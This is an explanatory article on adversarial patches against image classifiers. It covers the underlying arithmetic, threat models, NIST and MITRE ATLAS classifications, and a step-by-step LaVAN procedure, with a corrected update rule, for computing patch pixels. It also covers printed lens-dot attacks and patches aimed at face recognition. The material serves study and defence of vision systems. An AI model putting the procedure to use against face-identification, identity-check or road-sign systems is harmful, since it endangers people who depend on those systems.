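# Adversarial patches against image classifiers, on screen and in print

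## What an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a sticker from an ordinary colour printer on the table, left the banana in place, and took another photograph. VGG16, unmodified, labelled this one "toaster" with 99% confidence. When the team pasted a plain photograph of a toaster into test images, it fooled classifiers far less often than the computed patch did.

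The 99% should not be read as a typical result, because it comes from one table and one classifier, and the team computed the sticker with access to VGG16's internals. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested patches more broadly in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They took patches that other researchers had optimised against three older networks and applied them to 5,000 images. VGG16's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 46.5%. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a classifier of a newer design called a vision transformer, fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%. Patches still work, but how well depends a great deal on the model and on whether the attacker built the patch for it.

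The meaning of "patch" varies slightly between papers. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the word only for physical patterns attached to real objects, while *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) applies it to any localised change to an image, printed or not. The wider sense is more useful here because most experiments paste the patch into an image file and never print it.

### From pixels to a label

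A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An 800 by 600 photograph therefore contains 1.44 million numbers. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that 0.5 is mid-grey. The figures below use that scale unless otherwise noted.

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments on patches, has 1,000 labels. In the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, each label has its own set of weights, one per pixel value, and the logit is the sum of every value times its weight, plus a constant. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, works through an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2 on the 0-to-255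 scale. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat logit is −96.8, mostly because the second pixel contributes −115.5. VGG16 is much deeper, with many layers of weighted sums and a simple non-linear function between them, but it also produces one logit per label.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by their total, which makes them add up to 1. In the slides' example, raising e to logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

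Only the gaps between logits matter in this calculation, so adding ten to every logit would change nothing. The second label above leads the first by 1.9, and e to the power 1.9 is about 6.7, so the second label comes out about 6.7 times as probable. An attacker who wants "toaster" can therefore leave the evidence for "banana" in place and push the toaster logit above the others. A lead of a few units already gives a confidence near 100%. VGG16's 99% on the tabletop measures such a lead, not how much the scene resembles a toaster to a viewer.

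The attacker uses a gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would rise if that value alone rose slightly. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. For a deep network, backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead.

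### Adversarial examples

An adversarial patch is a kind of adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". In one figure, the network classified every altered picture as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness steps.

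The direction of a change to an image matters as well as its size. Szegedy and his co-workers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes computed against a specific network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, left that network with none right. In random noise, some pixel changes raise the logit and others lower it, so their effects mostly cancel, while computed changes all push the logit the same way.

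*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a common definition of an adversarial example: an input designed to make a model err although it resembles a valid input to a human. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker leaves the training process alone and alters the input to a finished model.

On a strict reading, a patch does not fit the definition, since the picture with the sticker in it is plainly different from the picture without. Wiyatno and colleagues allow for this by separating imperceptible changes from visible but inconspicuous ones. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, instead emphasize that a patch alters the image in a way that, by human intuition, should not change the label. A person who sees the table with the sticker on it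 still sees a banana. This seems the better test for patches, and it also fits the practical worry, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, as Brown and colleagues point out, and a passer-by who does notice the sticker may take it for art.

### Faint everywhere, or strong in one place

Comparing the two kinds of attack requires a way to measure how much each changes an image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures, all calculated from the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and altered images.

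- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however little or much.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every difference, add them up, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the single largest difference anywhere in the image.

In a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing one pixel from black to white has an L0, L2 and L-infinity size of 1. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each also has an L2 size of 1, but an L0 size of 100 and an L-infinity size of 0.1.

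Classic adversarial examples keep L-infinity tiny and leave L0 free. Every pixel may move, but none by more than a small limit, usually written ε (epsilon). In a famous case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set ε to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and turned a correctly labelled panda into a confident "gibbon". (They give that step as 0.007, because the classifier they attacked, GoogLeNet, converts pixel values to a scale of its own; from 0 to 1 it is about 0.004.)

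An adversarial patch is a visible change confined to a small area of an image. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) contrasts its patches with earlier work, which had mostly used noise too faint to see and spread over the entire image. Inside the patch, the attacker may set a pixel to any value, so the L-infinity size of the change can reach its maximum of 1 while L0 stays low. The altered pixels must also lie together, as they do on a sticker. A low L0 alone does not require this, since it would also permit a few hundred altered pixels scattered across the picture.

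The usual way to write this down is a replacement formula:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered image that goes into the classifier. The mask m is an array of the same shape as the image, with a 1 at every pixel the attacker may replace and a 0 everywhere else. The array d holds the attacker's chosen pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The altered image therefore keeps the original pixel where m is 0 and takes its value from d where m is 1. In the experiments of Karmon and colleagues, the image measured 299 by 299 pixels and the mask marked a square of 42 by 42, so the attacker could change 1,764 of the 89,401 pixels, or about 2%. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on defence, uses the same equation with a rectangular mask and arbitrary content.

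A patch replaces the pixels under its mask, whereas faint noise adds a small amount to the existing values. The result under the mask therefore doesn't depend on the original pixels. An opaque sticker hides whatever is behind it in much the same way, which is a good part of why the formula carries over so naturally to the physical world.

### A case small enough to work by hand

In a simple example, an attacker wants a linear classifier to assign a certain target label to a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels. The target label's logit currently trails the leading label's by 1.5. Each pixel has a weight of size 0.4 on this gap, so changing a pixel by a full unit, the difference between black and white, narrows or widens the gap by 0.4. The sign of the weight determines whether brightening or darkening the pixel helps the attacker.

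The first case is faint noise, where the attacker may move every pixel by at most 0.03. Moving each pixel by the full amount in the direction that helps the target gains 100 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2. This is the largest gain possible within the limit, and the target still trails by 0.3.

In a patch attack, the attacker may replace only a 3 by 3 block of pixels. If all nine are mid-grey, each can move by 0.5, to pure white or pure black depending on the sign of its weight. The gain is 9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8, which puts the target ahead by 0.3.

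| | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | Gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every pixel | 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.2 | target trails by 0.3 |
| Patch of nine pixels | 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | target leads by 0.3 |

If these were the only two labels, softmax would give the target a probability of 18% at the start, 43% after the noise and 57% after the patch.

Patches are not the stronger attack in general. The noise failed because of the limit on it, and at 0.04 per pixel it would have gained 1.6 and succeeded. With equal weights, only the total movement matters, which is 3.0 for the noise and 4.5 for the patch. The example also has very few pixels, only 100, and noise can gain more on a larger image without moving any single pixel further. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the most noise can gain against a linear model is ε, the limit per pixel, times the average size of a weight times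 the number of pixels. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with 1.6% errors, and noise with an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The same formula works for a patch if the number of covered pixels replaces the total. A patch that covers 2% of the image and moves its pixels by 0.5 gains as much as noise of 0.01 over the whole image. The patch's advantage is that it leaves the other 98% of the image alone, as an attack with a sticker must.

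Goodfellow and his co-authors thought this arithmetic carried over quite far to deep networks, since they held that networks are vulnerable precisely because they behave so much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found evidence against it. The original image and its adversarial counterpart did not lie in a single region where the network is linear, and the network was markedly less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random one. If anything, this matters more for patches, because a patch may move a pixel across its whole range and the gradient at the starting point is only a guide to small moves. In practice, attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The toy case correctly shows how small pushes add up and what the two kinds of limit permit, but it is not a reliable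 way to predict how large a patch VGG16 can withstand.

### One label for the whole scene

A classifier gives one label to the whole image, whereas an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box separately. If a patch next to a banana makes "toaster" the class with the highest logit, the classifier labels the whole image "toaster", even though the banana is still in view.

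Classifiers face this forced choice even without an attacker. In ImageNet's classification task, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), every photograph has one correct label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the validation images and found that 33.3% of them deserved more than one. The official label typically came from the search query that had retrieved the photograph, and often did not match the most prominent object. A network trained on such data learns to pick one object even when a picture contains several.

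Brown and colleagues expected detectors to fare better because a detector labels each object separately. A toaster patch would get its own "toaster" box, and the other objects would keep theirs. The evidence is mixed. Lee and Kolter saw roughly this behaviour with an earlier method, DPatch, which optimises the patch to be detected as an object. The detector often found the patch with high confidence and still found everything else. But when they optimised a patch to make the detector fail on the real objects, it suppressed detections well away from the patch. At the usual confidence threshold, the mean average precision of the detector YOLOv3 (a standard score for finding and naming objects) dropped from 40.9% to 7.2%. The effect was weaker on distant objects and failed on those the detector was most confident about. Giving a single label makes a classifier easy to attack, but it cannot fully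 explain why a small region has so much influence.

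## The threat model: what the attacker may change, know and want

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. A success rate means little without one. For example, Kumar and Agarwal's result for ViT-B/16 applies only to patches computed on other networks. Their test did not include patches computed on ViT-B/16 itself, which would fall under a different threat model.

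### The set of images an attacker can produce

The replacement formula x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d becomes a threat model once it comes with a list of the masks and pixel values the attacker may use. The images an attacker can make from an original x then form a set:

A(x) = { (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d : m ∈ M, d ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ }

M is the set of permitted masks, which fixes the patch's shape, area and possible positions, and n is the number of values in the image. The attacker can set any values under the mask but can't change those outside it, and A(x) is the set of images they can make from x this way. An untargeted attack on x succeeds if the attacker finds an image in A(x) that the classifier gets wrong. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives that image the label the attacker chose.

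If the patch is a 42 by 42 square in a 299 by 299 image, it has 258 possible positions across and 258 down, so M contains 66,564 masks. The patch holds 5,292 values, each with 256 brightness levels, which allows 256 to the power 5,292 different patches, a number with more than 12,000 digits. A defender can check every position, though not every possible patch content, and defences that offer guarantees rely on this.

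M can also include masks with several separate regions. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* deals with a well-known attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who put black and white stickers on road signs. Two 42 by 42 squares can be placed in roughly 2.2 billion pairs of positions, so a defence that assumes a single patch may be of little use against an attacker who uses two.

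Attacks also differ in the limits they place on d. Karmon and colleagues tested one version of their attack that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 and another that lets them go beyond that range. They compare the second to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. No ordinary image file can store values outside the range, so this attacker would need to change the numbers after the software decodes the file and before the classifier receives them.

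### Area, and a comparison with faint noise

Research on faint noise commonly uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which means no value may change by more than about 0.031. The table compares such noise with the 42 by 42 patch, which covers 1.97% of the image, when each value in the patch changes by 0.5.

| | Values changed | Change per value | L2 size | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 | 268,203 | 0.031 | about 16 | about 8,400 |
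| Patch of 42 by 42 | 5,292 | 0.5 | about 36 | about 2,600 |

Which attack is larger depends on the measure. The patch has more than twice the L2 size of the noise but less than a third of its total absolute change. Against a linear classifier whose weights are all the same size, the total change is what matters, so the noise would have the larger effect even if every value in the patch changed by a full unit. At 0.5 per value, a patch would have to cover about 6.3% of the image to match the noise.

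A patch attacker can change pixels by more than the noise attacker's limit of 8/255, but a noise attacker can change pixels outside the area a patch may cover. Both can produce the same image only if its changes stay within 8/255 and inside a mask permitted to the patch attacker. Evidence that a model resists faint noise therefore doesn't show that it resists patches, which is one of the reasons Brown and colleagues give for studying patches.

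The area an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants. Brown and colleagues' patches had to produce a chosen label on any image and at any position, and they note that this takes a much larger patch than fooling the classifier on a single image. They contrast it with an attack by Su and colleagues, who found that changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image, or 0.1% of it, was enough to cause some wrong label on most images.

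The attacker controls the size of a printed patch but not its share of the photograph. A patch that covers 8% of the photograph covers only about 2% when the camera is twice as far away.

### Position and access

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) separates digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has captured them, from physical attacks, which change the object or the way the camera forms its image. It's useful to divide attacks further by whether they require access to the image file, the scene, the object or the camera, because each suggests a different attacker.

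An attacker with access to the image file knows exactly which pixels the patch will occupy. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes such a case in mobile identity checks, where the attacker bypasses the phone's camera and replaces its live feed in software. The patches of Karmon and colleagues also require access to the file. In their single-image tests, they placed the patch near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. A real attacker would probably not have to follow that rule. It makes more sense as a scientific control, since a patch that covers the main object might fool the classifier simply by hiding it. The researchers did not attempt a physical attack and were more interested in classifiers' blind spots.

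Brown and colleagues let the attacker put the patch anywhere in the camera's view, so the attack suits someone who can leave a sticker in a scene but can't touch the object the system is meant to recognise. The attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else will be in the picture, and could print a patch that someone else had computed and posted online.

An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign is more restricted, and can change the surface of the sign but not the sky or trees behind it. Similarly, someone who wants to fool a face-recognition system can change only the appearance of their own face. Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames for this purpose. Brown and colleagues point out that each pair was custom-made for one attacker's face and for a fixed orientation.

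### A sticker on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera doesn't have to change the scene. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a transparent sheet printed with a few small dots over a lens to make a classifier mislabel every object of one type that the camera sees. They had full access to the classifier, a ResNet-50.

A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a soft, see-through blot. Printing a smaller dot doesn't help beyond a certain point, because the blot becomes fainter instead of smaller. The attacker therefore can't draw the fine detail that most computed patterns use. Li and colleagues model each blot by mixing the original pixel x with the colour of the dot γ:

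x' = (1 − α) x + α γ, where α = α_max · exp(−(s² / r²)^β)

Here s is the pixel's distance from the centre of the blot, r is the blot's radius, α_max is its opacity at the centre and β controls how sharply it fades. This is the patch formula with a soft mask, which can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. In one of their illustrations, α_max is 0.3, β is 1 and r is 40 pixels. A black blot with these settings would darken a white pixel at its centre from 1 to 0.7, and one 40 pixels away to about 0.89. Strictly speaking, this attacker falls outside the patch threat model, because the original image still shows through and the attacker can't choose the pixel values freely.

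Most settings of the formula describe blots that nobody could print, so the team started with real dots. Keeping the camera fixed, they photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot, then adjusted the formula until its output matched the photograph with the dot as closely as possible. After fitting 50 dots this way, they fixed the radius, opacity and fading and kept ten printable colours, which left only the colour and position of each dot to choose. For each dot in turn, their program tried all ten colours at every point on a 45 by 45 grid, or 20,250 options, and kept the one that did most to move the classifier's predictions for training images of the object away from the correct label and towards the target. It repeated this until the result stopped improving, then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

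In digital tests on ImageNet photographs, six dots cut the share of keyboards that ResNet-50 labelled correctly from 85% to 48%, and it called 36% of them a computer mouse. For the physical tests, the team printed the dots on an office laser printer and filmed real objects through the sticker from various angles and distances. They made five such videos of 1,000 frames each, with a different pair of object and target label each time. The targeted success rate ranged from 43% to 61% of frames and averaged about 52%, while the classifier gave the correct label in 27%. (The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots.)

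In the digital tests, ResNet-50 almost never gave the target label without the dots, so they clearly work. The 52% is less reliable than it would be with 5,000 unrelated frames, because neighbouring frames look much alike and the videos cover only three kinds of object. Li and colleagues report no results for the same scenes filmed without the sticker, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy came from the dots and how much from awkward camera angles.

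Requiring the dots to be printable and faint made the attack less successful. Without those two requirements, a digital attack made the classifier label street signs as "projector" in 83% of test images, but the blots were too opaque to overlook and too bright to print.

### Knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Most patch attacks need less. The model's weights are usually enough, because an attacker can use them to compute gradients.

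A black-box attacker has no access to the weights but may be able to send images to the model. Some services return a score for each label, while others return only the winning label, which gives the attacker less information. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the model at all has to compute the patch on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. The taxonomy uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

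White-box access is less unrealistic than it may sound, because many organisations build on public models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that an attacker can download such a model and use it to prepare an attack on the real one. A RAND study of attacks on US military systems still calls the combination of white-box access and digital delivery the best case for the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues would study white-box attacks for a different reason, because a defence should be tested against the worst case.

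### Goal and scope

An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because any wrong label counts as a success, which on ImageNet means 999 of the 1,000 labels. In face recognition, an untargeted attack is called dodging, and a person on a watch list can use it by looking like anybody else. A targeted attack is called impersonation, and a thief needs it to open a particular account by looking like its owner.

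Targeted results are also better evidence that the pattern itself caused the error. As Li and colleagues point out, harmless changes such as a rotation or an unusual crop can make a classifier err, so some apparent untargeted successes would have happened without the pattern. Rotation alone is unlikely to make a classifier label a keyboard as a guitar pick. The definition of success can also change the success rate considerably. In one of Karmon and colleagues' tests, the rate rose from 79% to 98% when they counted any wrong label as a success instead of requiring the target label with at least 90% confidence.

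Scope is the range of images on which one patch has to work. An attacker making an image-specific patch sees the image before choosing the pixels, while an attacker making a universal patch must choose them without knowing the scene. Many physical attacks fall in between. Road-sign stickers have to work on only one sign, but from many distances and angles, and the lens sticker has to work on every object of one type. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face-recognition systems, treats scope as a separate dimension, alongside the attacker's knowledge, the goal and the kind of change.

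The table places five attacks on these dimensions.

| Attack | Position | Access | Knowledge | Goal | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster sticker | Anywhere in view | Scene | Weights of five models | Targeted | Universal |
| Corner patch | Off the main object | Image file | Weights | Targeted | One image, or universal in a second version |
| Road-sign stickers | On the sign | Object | Weights | Targeted | One sign, many views |
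| Eyeglass frames | On the wearer's face | Object | Weights, or queries only | Targeted or untargeted | One wearer |
| Lens dots | Over the lens | Camera | Weights | Targeted | All objects of one type |

No two rows match in every column, so a success rate from one row is weak evidence about another. The toaster sticker's entry under "knowledge" describes only the sticker in the famous photograph. In separate tests, Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four models and tried it on a fifth.

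### Does a patch need to be inconspicuous?

Brown and colleagues think the usual requirement that changes be invisible is often wrong, partly because many systems run with nobody checking the inputs. They also expect attackers to use whatever works best. If a developer has hardened a model against faint noise, a large, obvious change is the natural thing to try next. MITRE partly agrees, noting that whether people can perceive a change "may not always be a concern" for the attacker.

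The counterargument is that someone can notice a visible patch and take it down. Wei and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of physical attacks, because people can usually see a pattern that a camera can pick up. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to stickers on objects, and argue that people would probably mistake the dots used in their own attack for dust on the lens. This is plausible, but they did not test it on viewers. Brown and colleagues evidently saw some merit in the objection, since they also made disguised patches.

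How much a patch's visibility matters to the attacker depends on how long the patch must stay in place. Someone who holds a sticker up to the camera at an unattended gate needs it for only a second or two, and the gate will have opened before anyone reviews the footage. Stickers on a stop sign must stay up, in view of drivers and road crews, until the target car arrives. For testing a classifier, Brown and colleagues seem right to allow visible patches, because a test limited to invisible changes would miss attacks that work. Visibility matters more for estimating how often people will attempt such attacks, since the risk of being caught can deter them.

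### How NIST and MITRE classify physical attacks

The NIST taxonomy has no separate category for patches. It sorts attacks on classifiers and similar models mainly by the harm they do, and places evasion under "integrity violations", where the attacker makes a system perform badly at its task. Evasion has the identifier NISTAML.022, and black-box evasion has NISTAML.025. The part on white-box evasion gives "physically realizable attacks" only a paragraph and no identifier, citing the eyeglass frames and the road-sign stickers. This placement is awkward because whether an attack is physical does not depend on what the attacker knows, and Sharif and colleagues also tried their frames in a black-box setting.

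ATLAS instead describes the steps of an attack, so a printed patch falls under several entries in its July 2026 release. Computing the pattern comes under "Craft Adversarial Data" (AML.T0043), which has sub-entries for white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer from another model. Making the sticker comes under "Physical Countermeasures" (AML.T0008.003), which explicitly covers adversarial patterns on stickers and T-shirts. Placing it where the system collects its data is "Physical Environment Access" (AML.T0041), and the resulting error is "Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015). This breakdown suits patches better because it separates the attacker's knowledge from their access.

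Both catalogues also record real attacks, which so far have been cruder than a computed patch. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. ATLAS includes the case of a man who wore the same wig in his selfies as in the photographs on his forged licences, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. ATLAS grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Changing an input by hand is graded "realized", while all three ways of computing the change, along with both physical entries, are graded only "demonstrated". Its closest case to a patch attack is a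 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own red team used physical means to make a commercial face-identification service return an identity the team had chosen.

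## Computing the pixels of a patch

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can start from a plain square and adjust its pixels a little at a time until the classifier gives the chosen label. LaVAN (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), a method by Karmon and colleagues, does this in a few lines of code. Researchers still test defences against it, as Khanal, Faid and Narayan did in *Filtered-ViT* (2025).

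### The procedure

1. Fix the mask m, the target label and the confidence at which to stop, for example 90%. Set every patch value in d to zero, which makes a black square.
2. Paste the patch into the image with the replacement formula, x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d.
3. Run the classifier on x' and find the target's strongest rival, the other label with the highest logit.
4. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the target's logit minus the rival's logit.
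5. Move each value under the mask a small step in the direction that increases this difference. Leave the rest of the image alone.
6. Clip the patch to the valid range, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the target's probability reaches the chosen confidence or the steps run out.

Steps 5 and 6 together are:

d ← clip( d + η · m ⊙ (∇Z_target − ∇Z_rival) )

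Z is a logit, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The algorithm in the LaVAN paper has a minus sign instead of the plus, which would push the target's logit down. This is evidently a mistake, because the paper's objective is to maximise the difference. Khanal and colleagues repeat the minus sign in their version.

The table shows one step for three values in a patch, with invented gradients and η set to 0.1.

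| Value | Before | Target's gradient | Rival's gradient | Difference | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | +1.0 | +3.0 | −2.0 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

If the gradients stayed constant over the step, the target would gain 1.15 on its rival, 0.9 of it from value A. With the minus sign, it would lose 1.4.

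Some attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry and change every pixel value by the same amount. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write the step this way in *STRAP-ViT*, with the correct plus sign. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) use a step size of 2/255 in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, so a value needs about 128 steps to go from black to white.

### Why the loss uses two labels

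Raising the target's logit isn't enough, as value C in the table shows. Brightening C would raise the target's logit, but it would raise the rival's three times as fast, so the step darkens C.

An attack has to push the correct label's probability below that of its strongest competitor, so just lowering it isn't enough. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives an example with two altered versions of the same small photograph. In one, the correct label's probability fell to 30.25% but was still the highest. In the other, the correct label had a probability of 34.74%, but another label's was higher.

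Karmon and colleagues define the rival in two ways, each of which has a weakness if taken literally. Their formula uses the classifier's original answer throughout, so the target can overtake "banana" while a third label stays ahead of both. Their algorithm uses whichever label is currently highest, so the target becomes its own rival as soon as it takes the lead. The two gradients then cancel and the patch stops changing, perhaps at 55% confidence. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by using the highest label other than the target, as in step 3 above.

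### Why it uses logits

An attacker could also maximise the target's probability, or the logarithm of its probability, as Brown and colleagues did for the toaster sticker. When only one rival matters, the gradients for all three choices point in the same direction but differ in size. If p is the target's current probability, a small increase in its lead over the rival raises the log-probability by 1 − p times that increase, and the probability by p(1 − p) times it.

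| Target's probability | Push from the logit difference | Push from the log-probability | Push from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Most attacks start near the top row, where the probability is almost flat and its gradient is very small. The log-probability gives a useful gradient there, but this weakens as the target approaches certainty, while the logit difference gives an equally strong gradient throughout. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which attacks classifiers of aerial and satellite images, uses a logit loss for this reason. The choice matters less with sign-only steps, since these ignore the size of the gradient.

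Karmon and colleagues say that using logits speeds up convergence but report no comparison. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for attacks that add faint noise to handwritten digits. One loss used the difference in probability between the target and the highest-scoring other class, and another used the same difference in logits. With randomly chosen targets, the probability version succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixels valid, and the logit version succeeded every time. Their attack also had to keep the total change small, and a weak gradient upsets the balance between that goal and reaching the target. A patch attack doesn't have to keep the change small, so a poor choice of loss would probably harm it less.

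### Valid pixels and impossible ones

The two versions of LaVAN mentioned earlier differ only in whether step 6 clips the pixel values. Karmon and colleagues call the clipped version the "image domain" and the unclipped version the "network domain". In the example above, an unclipped patch would keep the values 1.05 and −0.10 and gain 1.4 instead of 1.15.

Only image-domain results are relevant to printing, since no sticker can make a camera record a pixel value of 1.05. The researchers had to rescale their network-domain patches to show them in the paper, so a patch printed from the page would have different pixel values from the original. Network-domain results are still useful for studying the classifier, and they give a rough upper limit on how well a patch with valid pixels could work. Valid pixels don't guarantee that a printed patch will work, because printers cannot reproduce every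 colour.

Image files also store whole numbers, but the procedure produces fractions, so Carlini and Wagner round the values at the end. They note that rounding rarely affects an attack that changes pixels by 10% of the range, and patches usually change them by more. They also compared clipping after each step with two other ways of keeping pixels valid, and found that the choice made little difference with the best loss functions.

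### Results on single images

Karmon and colleagues tested patches made for one image and one position, using random combinations of image, target label and location. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with 42 by 42 patches near the corners of the image and allowed up to 10,000 steps for each. The patch brought the target to at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases. It made the target the top label, at any confidence, in 91% of cases and changed the original label in 98%.

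All three figures are for the network domain, so they are weak evidence about printed patches. The number of trials is also unclear. The paper gives it as 100 in the set-up and 110 in the results, and later mentions 75 successes out of 100, which doesn't match the 79%. The discrepancy matters little, because with about 100 trials a measured rate of 79% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 70% and 86%.

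Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, ran a much larger test of LaVAN with valid pixels. They attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a random target for each image, a random position along the border and at most 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00% with a 42 by 42 patch, to 2.79% with a 52 by 52 patch and to 0.78% with a 60 by 60 patch, which covers about 4% of the image. Even the smallest patch overturned around 85% of the answers that had been right. This test is the better guide to what LaVAN can do within an ordinary image file, although any wrong label counts as a success.

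Newer designs are no safer when the attacker has their weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested LaVAN on ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that lost only 2.4 points to Kumar and Agarwal's borrowed patches. With full access to the model, they made 40-by-40-pixel patches that cut its accuracy from 80.5% to 7.4%, and 50-by-50 patches that cut it to 0.3%. The exact figures may be unreliable, since another table in the paper lists an accuracy of 100.3%, but the drop is far too large for misprints to explain.

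Much smaller patches also work, though less reliably. Gu and colleagues used squares of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image, against two networks they had trained the same way: ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. Their attack lowered the correct label's probability instead of using LaVAN's two-label loss. It fooled ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images and DeiT-small on 61.5%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the rates dropped to 7.4% and 24.9%. Successful untargeted attacks needed an average of 455 steps on ResNet-50 and 294 on DeiT-small, so a limit of 10,000 steps is generous.

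A patch this small depends on being able to change its pixels by any amount. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) kept a tight limit on the strength of the changes and shrank the area they covered. It tested 50 images on Inception v3 and counted any wrong label within 250 steps as a success. One standard attack succeeded every time when it could alter the whole image, but only 36% of the time when confined to a quarter of it, and the successful attempts took about 24 times as many steps. The success rate of an attack that penalised large changes without forbidding them fell only from 82% to 72%.

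### One pixel to the side

When Karmon and colleagues shifted a finished single-image patch by one pixel in any direction, Inception v3 went back to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed when they moved it to another image, unless they copied a wide border of the surrounding picture with it.

Naseer and colleagues likewise found that a small change of position made the patch useless. When Gu and colleagues shifted their patches by one pixel, the patches fooled ResNet-50 less than 0.1% of the time and DeiT-small less than 0.3%. After a shift of exactly 16 pixels, they still fooled DeiT-small about 8% of the time. DeiT-small cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift lines the patch up with the next square.

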